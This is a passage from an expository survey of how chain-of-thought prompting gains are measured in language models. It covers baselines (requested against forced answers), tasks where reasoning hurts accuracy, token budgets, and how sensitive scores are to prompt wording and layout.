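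The sentence still added 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, and 14.1 for Llama. Llama gained more partly because it had more errors to correct, but the sentence also removed a larger share of them (43%, compared with 14% for Mathstral and 20% for Qwen2.5).

### Do coding prompts age?

The results for programming are less clear. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models on writing Python functions from real software projects. It compared a plain request with three alternatives: an instruction to think step by step, two examples of inputs and outputs, and a "contrastive" prompt that combines the instruction with examples of correct and incorrect reasoning. The table gives the average number of tasks solved, out of 195, over three runs.

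| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Two examples | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.7 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that prompts age differently in each model family, but their evidence that the step-by-step instruction has aged is weak. Only Mistral-7B gained from the instruction (GPT-3.5-Turbo did not), so only its successor could show that gain disappearing. That successor, Mistral-Large, is more than 17 times larger, so size could explain the difference. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. For example, with the plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69 tasks in one run and 75 in another.

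The evidence is clearer that examples still helped some newer models. GPT-4o solved almost 8 more tasks with the contrastive prompt, a gain of about 4 points, and Mistral-Large solved over 9 more with two examples. A grade-school word problem states everything the model needs, but a request for a function can leave the expected inputs and outputs unclear. Examples can supply this information, which even a model that reasons well may lack.

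### Has training made the prompt unnecessary?

These results may mean that models have learned in training to reason by default, and so gain nothing from being asked to. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where the sentence had little effect on Mathstral and Qwen2.5, and where Qwen-7B needed examples but the smaller, newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. Ariel and colleagues tested a stronger model, Qwen4-Max, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 16.0 points over a baseline that forced a direct answer, but 2.7 points over a baseline that only requested one. The gains differed mainly because the model often reasoned even when asked for a direct answer, so it still benefited greatly from written reasoning but hardly needed the prompt.

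The other interpretation is that the prompt still helps models trained less on step-by-step solutions. The strongest evidence for this is Llama-3.1-8B's 14-point gain on GSM8K and Mistral-7B's gain in programming. The gains of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B support a narrower claim, that examples help such models more than the instruction alone does.

Both readings can be true of different models, and the evidence supports both for grade-school mathematics. The claim that training on step-by-step solutions removes the gain is less certain, because none of these studies trained one model with and without such solutions. They compare finished models, which also differ in size, data and much else. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024.

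A small gain from chain-of-thought prompting on a new model may mean that the model already reasons without the prompt, or that the task never benefited much from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. An evaluator can distinguish the two explanations by reading the model's replies to the bare question. If those replies already contain the reasoning, the prompt has little to add. If the reasoning appears only with the prompt and scores still don't improve, the task is the more likely explanation.

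### Longer reasoning or better reasoning?

A chain of thought could help because its steps contain useful results, or because writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to separate these explanations. They sampled many replies to each question from 25 models, then paired shorter replies with replies at least 1.5 times as long that another model judged to follow the same plan. If length itself helps, the longer reply should be right more often.

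Chain-of-thought prompting did not help 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, where their longer replies scored 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to about zero. Five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) gained 1.9 points. Non-reasoning models showed no clear difference on MATH-500, but some benefited on the easier GSM8K, where Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

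Pairing replies that share a plan matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. Without pairing, longer replies from Qwen3-4B tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), which could look like harm from overthinking. The correlation nearly vanished when Wang and Reid compared replies with the same plan.

The study also examined what the extra text contained. Checking, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, distinguished longer replies that won from those that lost in both the DeepSeek models and other reasoning models, but restating and elaborating did not. This is a correlation, and the study did not test a prompt that asks for checks.

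In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite the same reasoning in short and long versions, hid the numbers and asked for the answer. The longer version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 1 to 4 points. This count is generous because it includes any combination that was positive under either of two methods for checking that the versions matched. Filler text of the same length, with no reasoning in it, produced none of the benefit, so a prompt that only makes replies longer is unlikely to help much. Similarly, Wani and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from high to the next level added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond.

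### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

The most extensive evidence of harm comes from tasks where the model has to discover a rule. For example, a prompt might show that [4, 7, 2] becomes [2, 7, 4] and [1, 5, 9] becomes [9, 5, 1], and then ask what [3, 8, 6] becomes. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of this type, with rules for lists, grids and artificial languages. Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average than answers after a chain of thought. The gap widened when the prompt contained more examples.

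The relative loss was largest on symbolic material, which seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A GSM8K problem calls for a familiar method, and the chain of thought helps the model carry it out. In Zheng and colleagues' tasks, the hard part is finding the method. When they tested the two stages separately on two datasets, models were worse at stating the rule than at applying a rule they were given.

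A second cause is the distance that reasoning puts between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Moving the model's reasoning before the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, but direct answers remained better. On two datasets, reciting irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than reasoning about the problem did, which suggests that wrong reasoning misleads the model as well as adding distance.

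Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, report larger losses in games with hidden rules. Models read short transcripts of play and had to state the rules, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues explain such failures with a simple model of how errors build up. If e is the distance between the current belief and the truth, then after each step

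new e = (1 − γα) × old e + noise.

Here γ is how far the model revises its belief, and α is how well the question it generates for itself fits the problem. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, each step leaves 60% of the previous error. With a misleading question, say α = −0.4, the error grows by 20% per step, so further reasoning makes the answer worse.

The game results compare different models, so they are weaker evidence about prompting than Zheng and colleagues' results. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own.

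Psychology offers another way to find tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting does harm. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three of these on which a chain of thought also lowers models' accuracy: classifying strings from an artificial grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. In all three, the relevant pattern is hard to put into words.

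Reasoning can also lower accuracy for one model but not another. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with its reasoning mode on and 89.9% with it off, while the mode made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that greater reasoning effort lowered accuracy on questions about what other people believe or intend, but helped with formal problems.

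Some apparent harm depends on which answers are scored as correct. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave seven models 200 short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. One argument starts from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. Classical logic accepts this argument, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, but most people reject it. Reasoning models accepted nearly every argument of this form and were marked wrong, because the study scored replies against everyday judgement. Non-reasoning models with a chain-of-thought prompt often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they shared a base model with a reasoning model.

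The basic prompt did not tell the models whether to use formal logic or common sense. When Ozeki and colleagues asked for everyday judgement, all the models moved towards it, but two reasoning models from OpenAI still followed formal logic about as often as common sense. This shows a limit to how far a prompt can steer them. The low scores under the basic prompt do not clearly show a failure of reasoning, because the same replies would have been correct by the standard of formal logic.

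## Choosing what to compare the prompt with

A gain is the difference between two accuracies, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the prompt. If a model scores 60% with chain-of-thought prompting, the gain is 40 points when its direct answers score 20%, and 10 points when they score 50%. The baseline also determines which explanations for a gain can be ruled out. A chain of thought differs from a direct answer in several ways. For example, it contains equations and uses more tokens, and either could account for a higher score.

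### Testing rival explanations

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested three rival explanations for why reasoning in worked examples helps, changing the solutions but keeping the questions the same. If reasoning helps only because it produces the right equation, then examples that show just an equation and an answer should work as well. If it helps only by allowing more computation, then a row of dots before the answer should also help. They used as many dots as there are characters in the equation that solves the problem. If reasoning in the examples only helps the model draw on knowledge from its training, then it should help even when it comes after the answer.

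The table gives accuracy for LaMDA 137B, averaged over five random orders of the examples.

| Solutions in the examples | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | ASDiv (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (baseline) | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
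| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

On GSM8K, none of the three alternatives beat the baseline, and the order of the examples changed the scores by less than half a point. However, equations alone produced most of the gain on SVAMP (5.6 of 7.2 points) and ASDiv (5.8 of 6.5), and nearly half of it on MAWPS. Wei and colleagues explain that a model can derive the equation directly from a problem with one or two steps, but not from a typical GSM8K problem.

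In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With equation-only examples, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. With full reasoning, it worked out that 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then added 4 to get 9, which is correct. (The wrong equation also happens to equal 9, so the model made an arithmetic mistake as well.)

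The dots are a weak test of the computation explanation. They were only as long as an equation, which is much shorter than a written solution, so they gave the model far less extra computation than a chain of thought does. Wang and Reid's later experiment was a fairer test because its filler was as long as the reasoning itself, and that filler did not help either.

The evidence against the third explanation is strongest on the artificial tasks, where the intermediate results have to be in the text before the model answers. When LaMDA joined the last letters of two names, it scored 77.5% when it reasoned before answering and 0.0% when it reasoned afterwards. On coin flips, the scores were 99.6% and 50.2%, and the second is about what guessing would get.

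### When the baseline already contains reasoning

These comparisons work only if the model answers directly in the baseline, but many newer models don't. Ariel and colleagues compare the problem to an A/B test in which the control group also gets the change. They reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the baseline.

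To measure the damage, they ran 29 open-weight models from five families in three conditions:

- **Chain of thought:** the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- **Requested baseline:** the prompt asks for the final answer alone, without any working.
- **Forced baseline:** the prompt matches that of the requested baseline, but the evaluator supplies the first characters of the answer and cuts the reply off after at most 16 more tokens.

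The measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting can depend on the baseline. In one MATH-500 question, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. With chain-of-thought prompting, a Qwen3 model reached the correct answer, 3/2, in 218 tokens. In the requested baseline, it explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal and also reached 3/2, in 84 tokens. In the forced baseline, it wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. So chain-of-thought prompting improved the answer over the forced baseline but not over the requested one.

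The models answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions, the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, and questions from 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Because wording alone can change accuracy, Ariel and colleagues ran every condition with 24 randomly chosen templates and averaged the gains.

A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that were long. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

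A long answer does not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another language model to classify 2,525 requested answers, and checked a sample of its labels against two human raters. The model labelled 63% of the long answers on GSM8K as containing a reasoning step, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

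Stricter wording made long answers less common but didn't eliminate them. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it read "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings of the request that the team tried.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same persistence in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, and showed that it depends on the answer format. They turned off each model's reasoning mode or set it to its lowest level, and had a language model judge whether the visible reply contained reasoning.

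| Type of question | No further instruction: replies with reasoning (%) | Told to answer without any reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended (GSM8K, MATH) | 99.7 | 62.0 |

How often a model's replies include reasoning depends on the format of the question as well as its subject. When Lei and colleagues turned numeric multiple-choice questions into yes/no checks of a proposed answer, the share of Qwen3-32B's replies with reasoning fell from 87% to 37%. A requested baseline is therefore most misleading for open-ended mathematics, where chain-of-thought prompting also helps most, and it makes that benefit look smaller than it is.

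### How often the baseline changes the ranking

Reasoning in the requested baseline shrinks the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Models differ greatly in how often they reason there, so the choice of baseline changes how they rank by gain. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more under each baseline. Changing the baseline reversed the order for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching between two random templates under the same baseline reversed it for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

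Some of these reversals involve pairs of models with nearly equal gains, where the order hardly matters, but many do not. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those pairs still changed order.

The four largest open-weight models in the study show what happens. The table gives their results on GSM8K, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Long requested answers (%) | Requested accuracy (%) | Forced accuracy (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
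|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | +38.8 | +60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | +40.4 | +40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | +56.8 | +45.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 | +25.8 | +27.8 |

Llama gained less than Mistral and Qwen over the requested baseline, but more than either over the forced baseline, in which the evaluator began the reply. Llama had reasoned in many of its requested answers, and it lost the benefit of that reasoning when the evaluator began the reply. Mistral almost never wrote a long answer, so its gains over the two baselines were similar. Qwen also almost never wrote a long answer, yet it scored 11 points higher on the forced baseline than on the requested one. Reasoning in the requested answers cannot explain that difference, so beginning the reply must change something else about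 how Qwen answers.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, F accuracy in the forced baseline and R accuracy in the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F, and so C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

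In words, the gain over the requested baseline is the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers.

The correction works well for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, 79% of its answers under the requested baseline were long, and every long mathematics answer in the judge's sample contained reasoning. The model gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5), so the correction predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points (1.5 to 3.9).

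The assumptions are only roughly true for the 29 models. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers, so they gave much, but not all, of the benefit of chain of thought. The formula also treats the gain as equal on questions with long and short answers, although models wrote long answers more often on harder questions. Even so, it reduced the number of pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 406, from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

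The correction failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had held back to test their findings. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so a long reply often contains only an answer. Only 20% of the replies over 16 tokens contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also added so little that small differences between the baselines changed the order of the models. The two baselines gave different orders for 84 of 406 pairs of models, and the correction left 88 pairs in the wrong order. The correction also cannot help with a model like Qwen3.5-122B, because w is close to zero and the formula barely changes the gain.

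### Published conclusions that depend on the baseline

Support for the claim that larger models gain more depends on the baseline. It was stronger with the requested baseline on MATH-500 and with the forced baseline on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the claim held in at most half of the eight model series with either baseline.

Ariel and colleagues also compared models by accuracy instead of size. On MATH-500, a model that scored 10 points higher in the forced baseline gained about 10.7 points more from chain-of-thought prompting. With the requested baseline, a model with the same 10-point advantage gained only 0.3 points more. On BIG-Bench Hard, the extra gain was 8.2 points with the forced baseline and 3.3 points with the requested one. On GSM8K, more accurate models seemed to gain more under one baseline and less under the other, though neither trend was clear by itself.

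This may explain why published claims conflict. Some researchers reported that chain-of-thought prompting helps large models most, and others that it helps older or smaller models that do not reason unprompted. The second claim is based on requested baselines, which understate the gain for any model that reasons unprompted.

Few-shot prompting gives an even clearer reversal. Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions, with answers but no reasoning, before each test question. Adding these examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average within the requested baseline, but raised it by 2.9 points within the forced baseline. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. This lowered accuracy where the models had been free to reason, but not in the forced baseline, where they were already answering without reasoning.

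The result is also relevant to the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues. Their baseline included answer-only examples, which probably kept it closer to a true direct answer than a request without examples would have.

Some conclusions hold under both baselines. Chain-of-thought prompting helped the symbolic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard more than the language tasks, by 14.5 points with the requested baseline and 18.2 with the forced one.

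### What the wrong baseline costs

Chain-of-thought prompting uses more tokens, so a team running many models might reserve it for those that gain most. Ariel and colleagues calculated how much accuracy such a team would lose if it chose a third of the models with one baseline and then used the models under the other. The losses below are in points of accuracy per chosen model, compared with choosing under the baseline the team then uses.

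| Benchmark | Chosen by forced gains, used with a request | Chosen by requested gains, used with forced answers | Gain of the best possible third, with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.8 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 68.9 |
| MATH-500 | 13.1 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 56.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 26.5 |

The range in the third column covers all three benchmarks. The loss on MATH-500 depends partly on one model that answered very differently when the evaluator wrote the start of the model's reply. Without that model, the loss is 9.6 points.

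Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w removes most of this loss in mathematics, and 50 questions are enough to estimate w well. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can use the requested baseline for half the questions in its trial and the forced baseline for the rest. In trials of 100 questions, this split had a smaller worst-case loss than either baseline alone on all four benchmarks, for example 1.8 points instead of 2.8 on GSM8K.

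The baseline matters much less to a team deciding separately for each model whether to use chain-of-thought prompting. When the rule was to use it wherever the gain exceeded 2, 5 or 10 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 3% to 16% of models. Most gains were well above any of these thresholds. The baseline matters mainly when an evaluator is ranking models or explaining why one gains more than another.

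### Requested or forced?

The requested baseline resembles ordinary use. A company that asks a model for a short answer gets whatever the model writes, including any reasoning, and wants to know whether a longer prompt would improve on that. But the result depends on the exact wording of the request. Rewording it changed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline.

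The forced baseline removes the written reasoning, so it is the better choice for testing whether reasoning helps at all. But models seldom have to continue an answer that someone else has begun, and some do it badly. Lei and colleagues started four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and let the models continue. Mean accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Most of the fall was probably due to the loss of reasoning, since almost every ordinary reply had contained some. The format also contributed, because some models left the box empty or reasoned inside it. Others gave an answer and then corrected it, but the scoring counted only the first box.

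Their yes/no questions give a cleaner estimate of how much forcing harms performance. When told to answer without reasoning, the models almost never reasoned, and the four that Lei and colleagues later forced scored about 84% with that instruction alone. Forcing lowered this to 75%. Since there was hardly any reasoning to remove, most of the 9-point drop must come from the forcing itself. Ariel and colleagues' stricter procedure may do less harm, but Qwen3.5-122B's 11-point rise on GSM8K shows that it also affects scores.

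The right baseline depends on the study's purpose. A study meant to guide the use of a model should use the request that its users will send. A study of reasoning itself should use the forced baseline, with a strict request as a check. If the two disagree for a model that gives few long answers, the forcing is the likely cause. Both kinds of study should report the exact request and the share of long answers, because readers cannot interpret the gain without them.

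### Which developers still allow a forced answer

Anyone can force an answer from an open-weight model by running it on their own hardware. With a commercial model, evaluators can do this only if the developer's interface lets them write the start of the reply, which developers call prefilling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend prefilling, and *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* calls it a "powerful technique" for steering the model and skipping preambles. But Claude 4.6 and all later models return an error when a request includes a prefill, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to the current models.

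| Model | Can the evaluator switch reasoning off? | Can the evaluator begin the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | No |
| Claude 4.5 models | Yes | Yes, with reasoning off |
| Qwen4-Max | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Yes |

Alibaba and Mistral still allow prefilling, and Ariel and colleagues used it with Qwen4-Max and Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek offers it as a beta feature, and its *Chat Completions API* describes a setting that makes the model start its reply with the evaluator's text. The sample code in *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* starts the reply with the opening of a Python code block and stops the model where the block closes, so that it cannot add an explanation. A forced baseline works the same way, with an answer box in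 place of the code block.

OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off in some models but not others. GPT-6.1 Terra has a reasoning setting of "none", while the lowest setting for the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol is "low".

Asking for a direct answer does not give a reliable baseline on a model that always reasons. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that such a line did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and the default effort is high. A strict token limit does not force a direct answer either, because the hidden reasoning counts towards the limit and the model may run out of tokens before it writes any answer.

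With such a model, both the chain-of-thought condition and the baseline contain reasoning, so a gain near zero does not show that reasoning is useless. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and by default nothing on its newer models, so a one-word answer may follow a long chain of thought. The billed output token count includes the hidden reasoning and is a better guide to how much the model reasoned than the visible reply. The evaluator can still compare a low effort setting with a high one, but that measures only the benefit of more reasoning over less.

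### Giving both conditions the same budget

A forced answer may take 12 tokens and a chain of thought 218, as in the question about Remmy. This difference is not a problem when testing whether written reasoning improves an answer. But to test whether the reasoning is worth the extra tokens, researchers should give the baseline the same number of tokens to use in some other way.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) makes the case for taking computation into account when comparing prompting strategies. It tested seven strategies with five models on five datasets, and its measure of performance included the amount of computation used. Elaborate strategies often look better partly because they use more computation. In "tree of thoughts", for instance, a model explores several lines of reasoning and evaluates its progress along each. Self-consistency, a much simpler method, proved highly competitive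 once the comparison accounted for computation. In this method, the evaluator samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer.

The same idea can strengthen a direct-answer baseline. Seventeen direct answers of 12 tokens each come to 204 tokens, slightly less than the one chain of thought about Remmy. Suppose the model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, and its answers are independent. A majority vote of 17 is then correct about 80% of the time, so voting alone gains 20 points. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the vote is correct about 20% of the time and makes things worse. (The evaluator has to sample at a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would give nearly the same answer 17 times.)

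Voting is therefore unlikely to close a gap like the one on GSM8K, where the typical model in Ariel and colleagues' study scored 26% with forced answers and 92% with a chain of thought. But it could easily account for a gain of a point or two, such as the average gain of 0.7 points that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts towards the budget. They usually count output tokens, which should include hidden reasoning. Worked examples add input tokens to every question, as does the second call to the model in Kojima and colleagues' method. Two conditions with the same number of output tokens can therefore differ in price and waiting time.

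## Choosing the wording, the answer format and the scoring rule

Two evaluators who agree on the baseline can still measure different gains if they phrase the prompt, lay out the question or find the answer in the reply differently. Each of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models. Part of the change comes from the model and part from the scoring, and better scoring can remove the second part.

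### Sixteen sentences on one benchmark

Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" against 15 other sentences on MultiArith, using text-davinci-002. Nine of the 16 sentences encourage reasoning, four discourage or misdirect it, and three are unrelated to the task.

| Sentence | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
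| Let's think about this logically. | encourages reasoning | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | encourages reasoning | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | encourages reasoning | 70.3 |
| Let's think | encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | encourages reasoning | 55.7 |
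| The answer is after the proof. | encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
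| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (direct answer) | baseline | 17.7 |

All nine sentences that encourage reasoning beat the baseline by at least 28 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on any one phrase, but its size varies with the wording. The nine sentences average 67.0%, a gain of 49 points, compared with the 61 points usually quoted. Removing the words "step by step" from the best sentence lowers the score by 21 points.

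The irrelevant sentences serve as a control. They scored slightly below the baseline, so adding text before the answer is not enough to raise the score. The low score for the sentence that asks for an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because a model that follows this instruction perfectly would score 0.

Kojima and colleagues tested the misleading and irrelevant sentences in August 2022, at least two months after the encouraging ones, and OpenAI could have changed the model in between. But the change would have to be very large to explain the 27-point gap between the worst encouraging sentence and the best misleading or irrelevant one.

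### Why the best of sixteen looks too good

An evaluator who tries 16 prompts and reports the highest score will tend to overstate what the winning prompt can do. Suppose that all 16 have a true accuracy of 70%. On 600 questions, the size of MultiArith, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 16 scores will be 1.77 standard errors too high on average, which gives 73.3%. With only 100 questions, it would be 78.1%. The "best" prompt would then seem to be 3 or 8 points better than it is, although all the prompts are equally good. (In practice the bias is smaller, because the prompts share the same questions and their errors overlap.)

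The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another. Luck of this size cannot explain a 61-point gain, and "Let's think step by step" also produced large gains on datasets not used in the comparison, such as GSM8K. But luck could easily explain why it beat "First," by about 8 questions.

Testing the best of the nine sentences on new questions removes the statistical bias, but that sentence is still not a typical prompt. Someone who writes their own request for reasoning should expect a score closer to the average of the nine than to the best.

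The choice of prompts can also decide which model wins a comparison. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. By choosing from about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks, an evaluator could put any of the six models first, including those that came last with the default prompts. All six were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

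### Different writers, different scores

Few-shot prompts contain more text, so more can vary. Wei and colleagues had three members of their team write out the reasoning for the same example questions, each in their own style. The table gives accuracy for LaMDA 137B, averaged over five random orders of the examples.

| Task | Answer only (%) | Writer A (%) | Writer B (%) | Writer C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
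| Coin flip | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Last letters of two names | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 |

Every writer's examples beat the baseline on every task, but Writer C's scored lowest on coin flips and highest on both sets of word problems. A team therefore can't test its example writers on one task and assume the best one will also be best on the others.

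Coin flips were also the only task where the order of the examples mattered much. The standard deviation across orders was 0.3 points with writer A's examples, 7.9 with writer B's and 11.1 with writer C's. A team that ran writer C's examples in a single order could easily have measured 60% or 82%. Wei and colleagues suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer make the model more likely to give that answer.

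In a preliminary test, the model had to reverse a list of five items. Two members of the team tried hard but could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote examples with which the model solved the task perfectly. With only the first two members' examples, the team might have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

### Layout and likelihood scoring

Punctuation and capital letters could matter a great deal in the models of 2023, though they should matter even less than wording. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt. For example, in the layout "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)", the rules can change the capitals, the colon and the double bar, but not the words "Passage" and "Answer". In multiple-choice questions, they can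 also change (A) to [A]. The examples and their order stay the same.

Sclar and colleagues sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, which is accuracy with the best layout minus accuracy with the worst. To save computation, they used half of their computing budget to search for the best layout and half for the worst, and tested the most likely candidates on more questions. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 layouts. Using larger models, adding examples or training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread.

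Layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, changing the layout gave the other a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so finding a generally good layout could not solve the problem.

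Ten layouts will usually miss the most extreme ones, which makes the measured spread too small. Noise makes it larger, because the highest and lowest of ten noisy scores would differ even if layout had no effect. The scoring method may also have contributed to the spread. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to each allowed answer and records the most probable one, instead of having the model write a reply. For options o₁ to oₖ, the recorded answer is the oᵢ with the highest p(oᵢ | I(q)).

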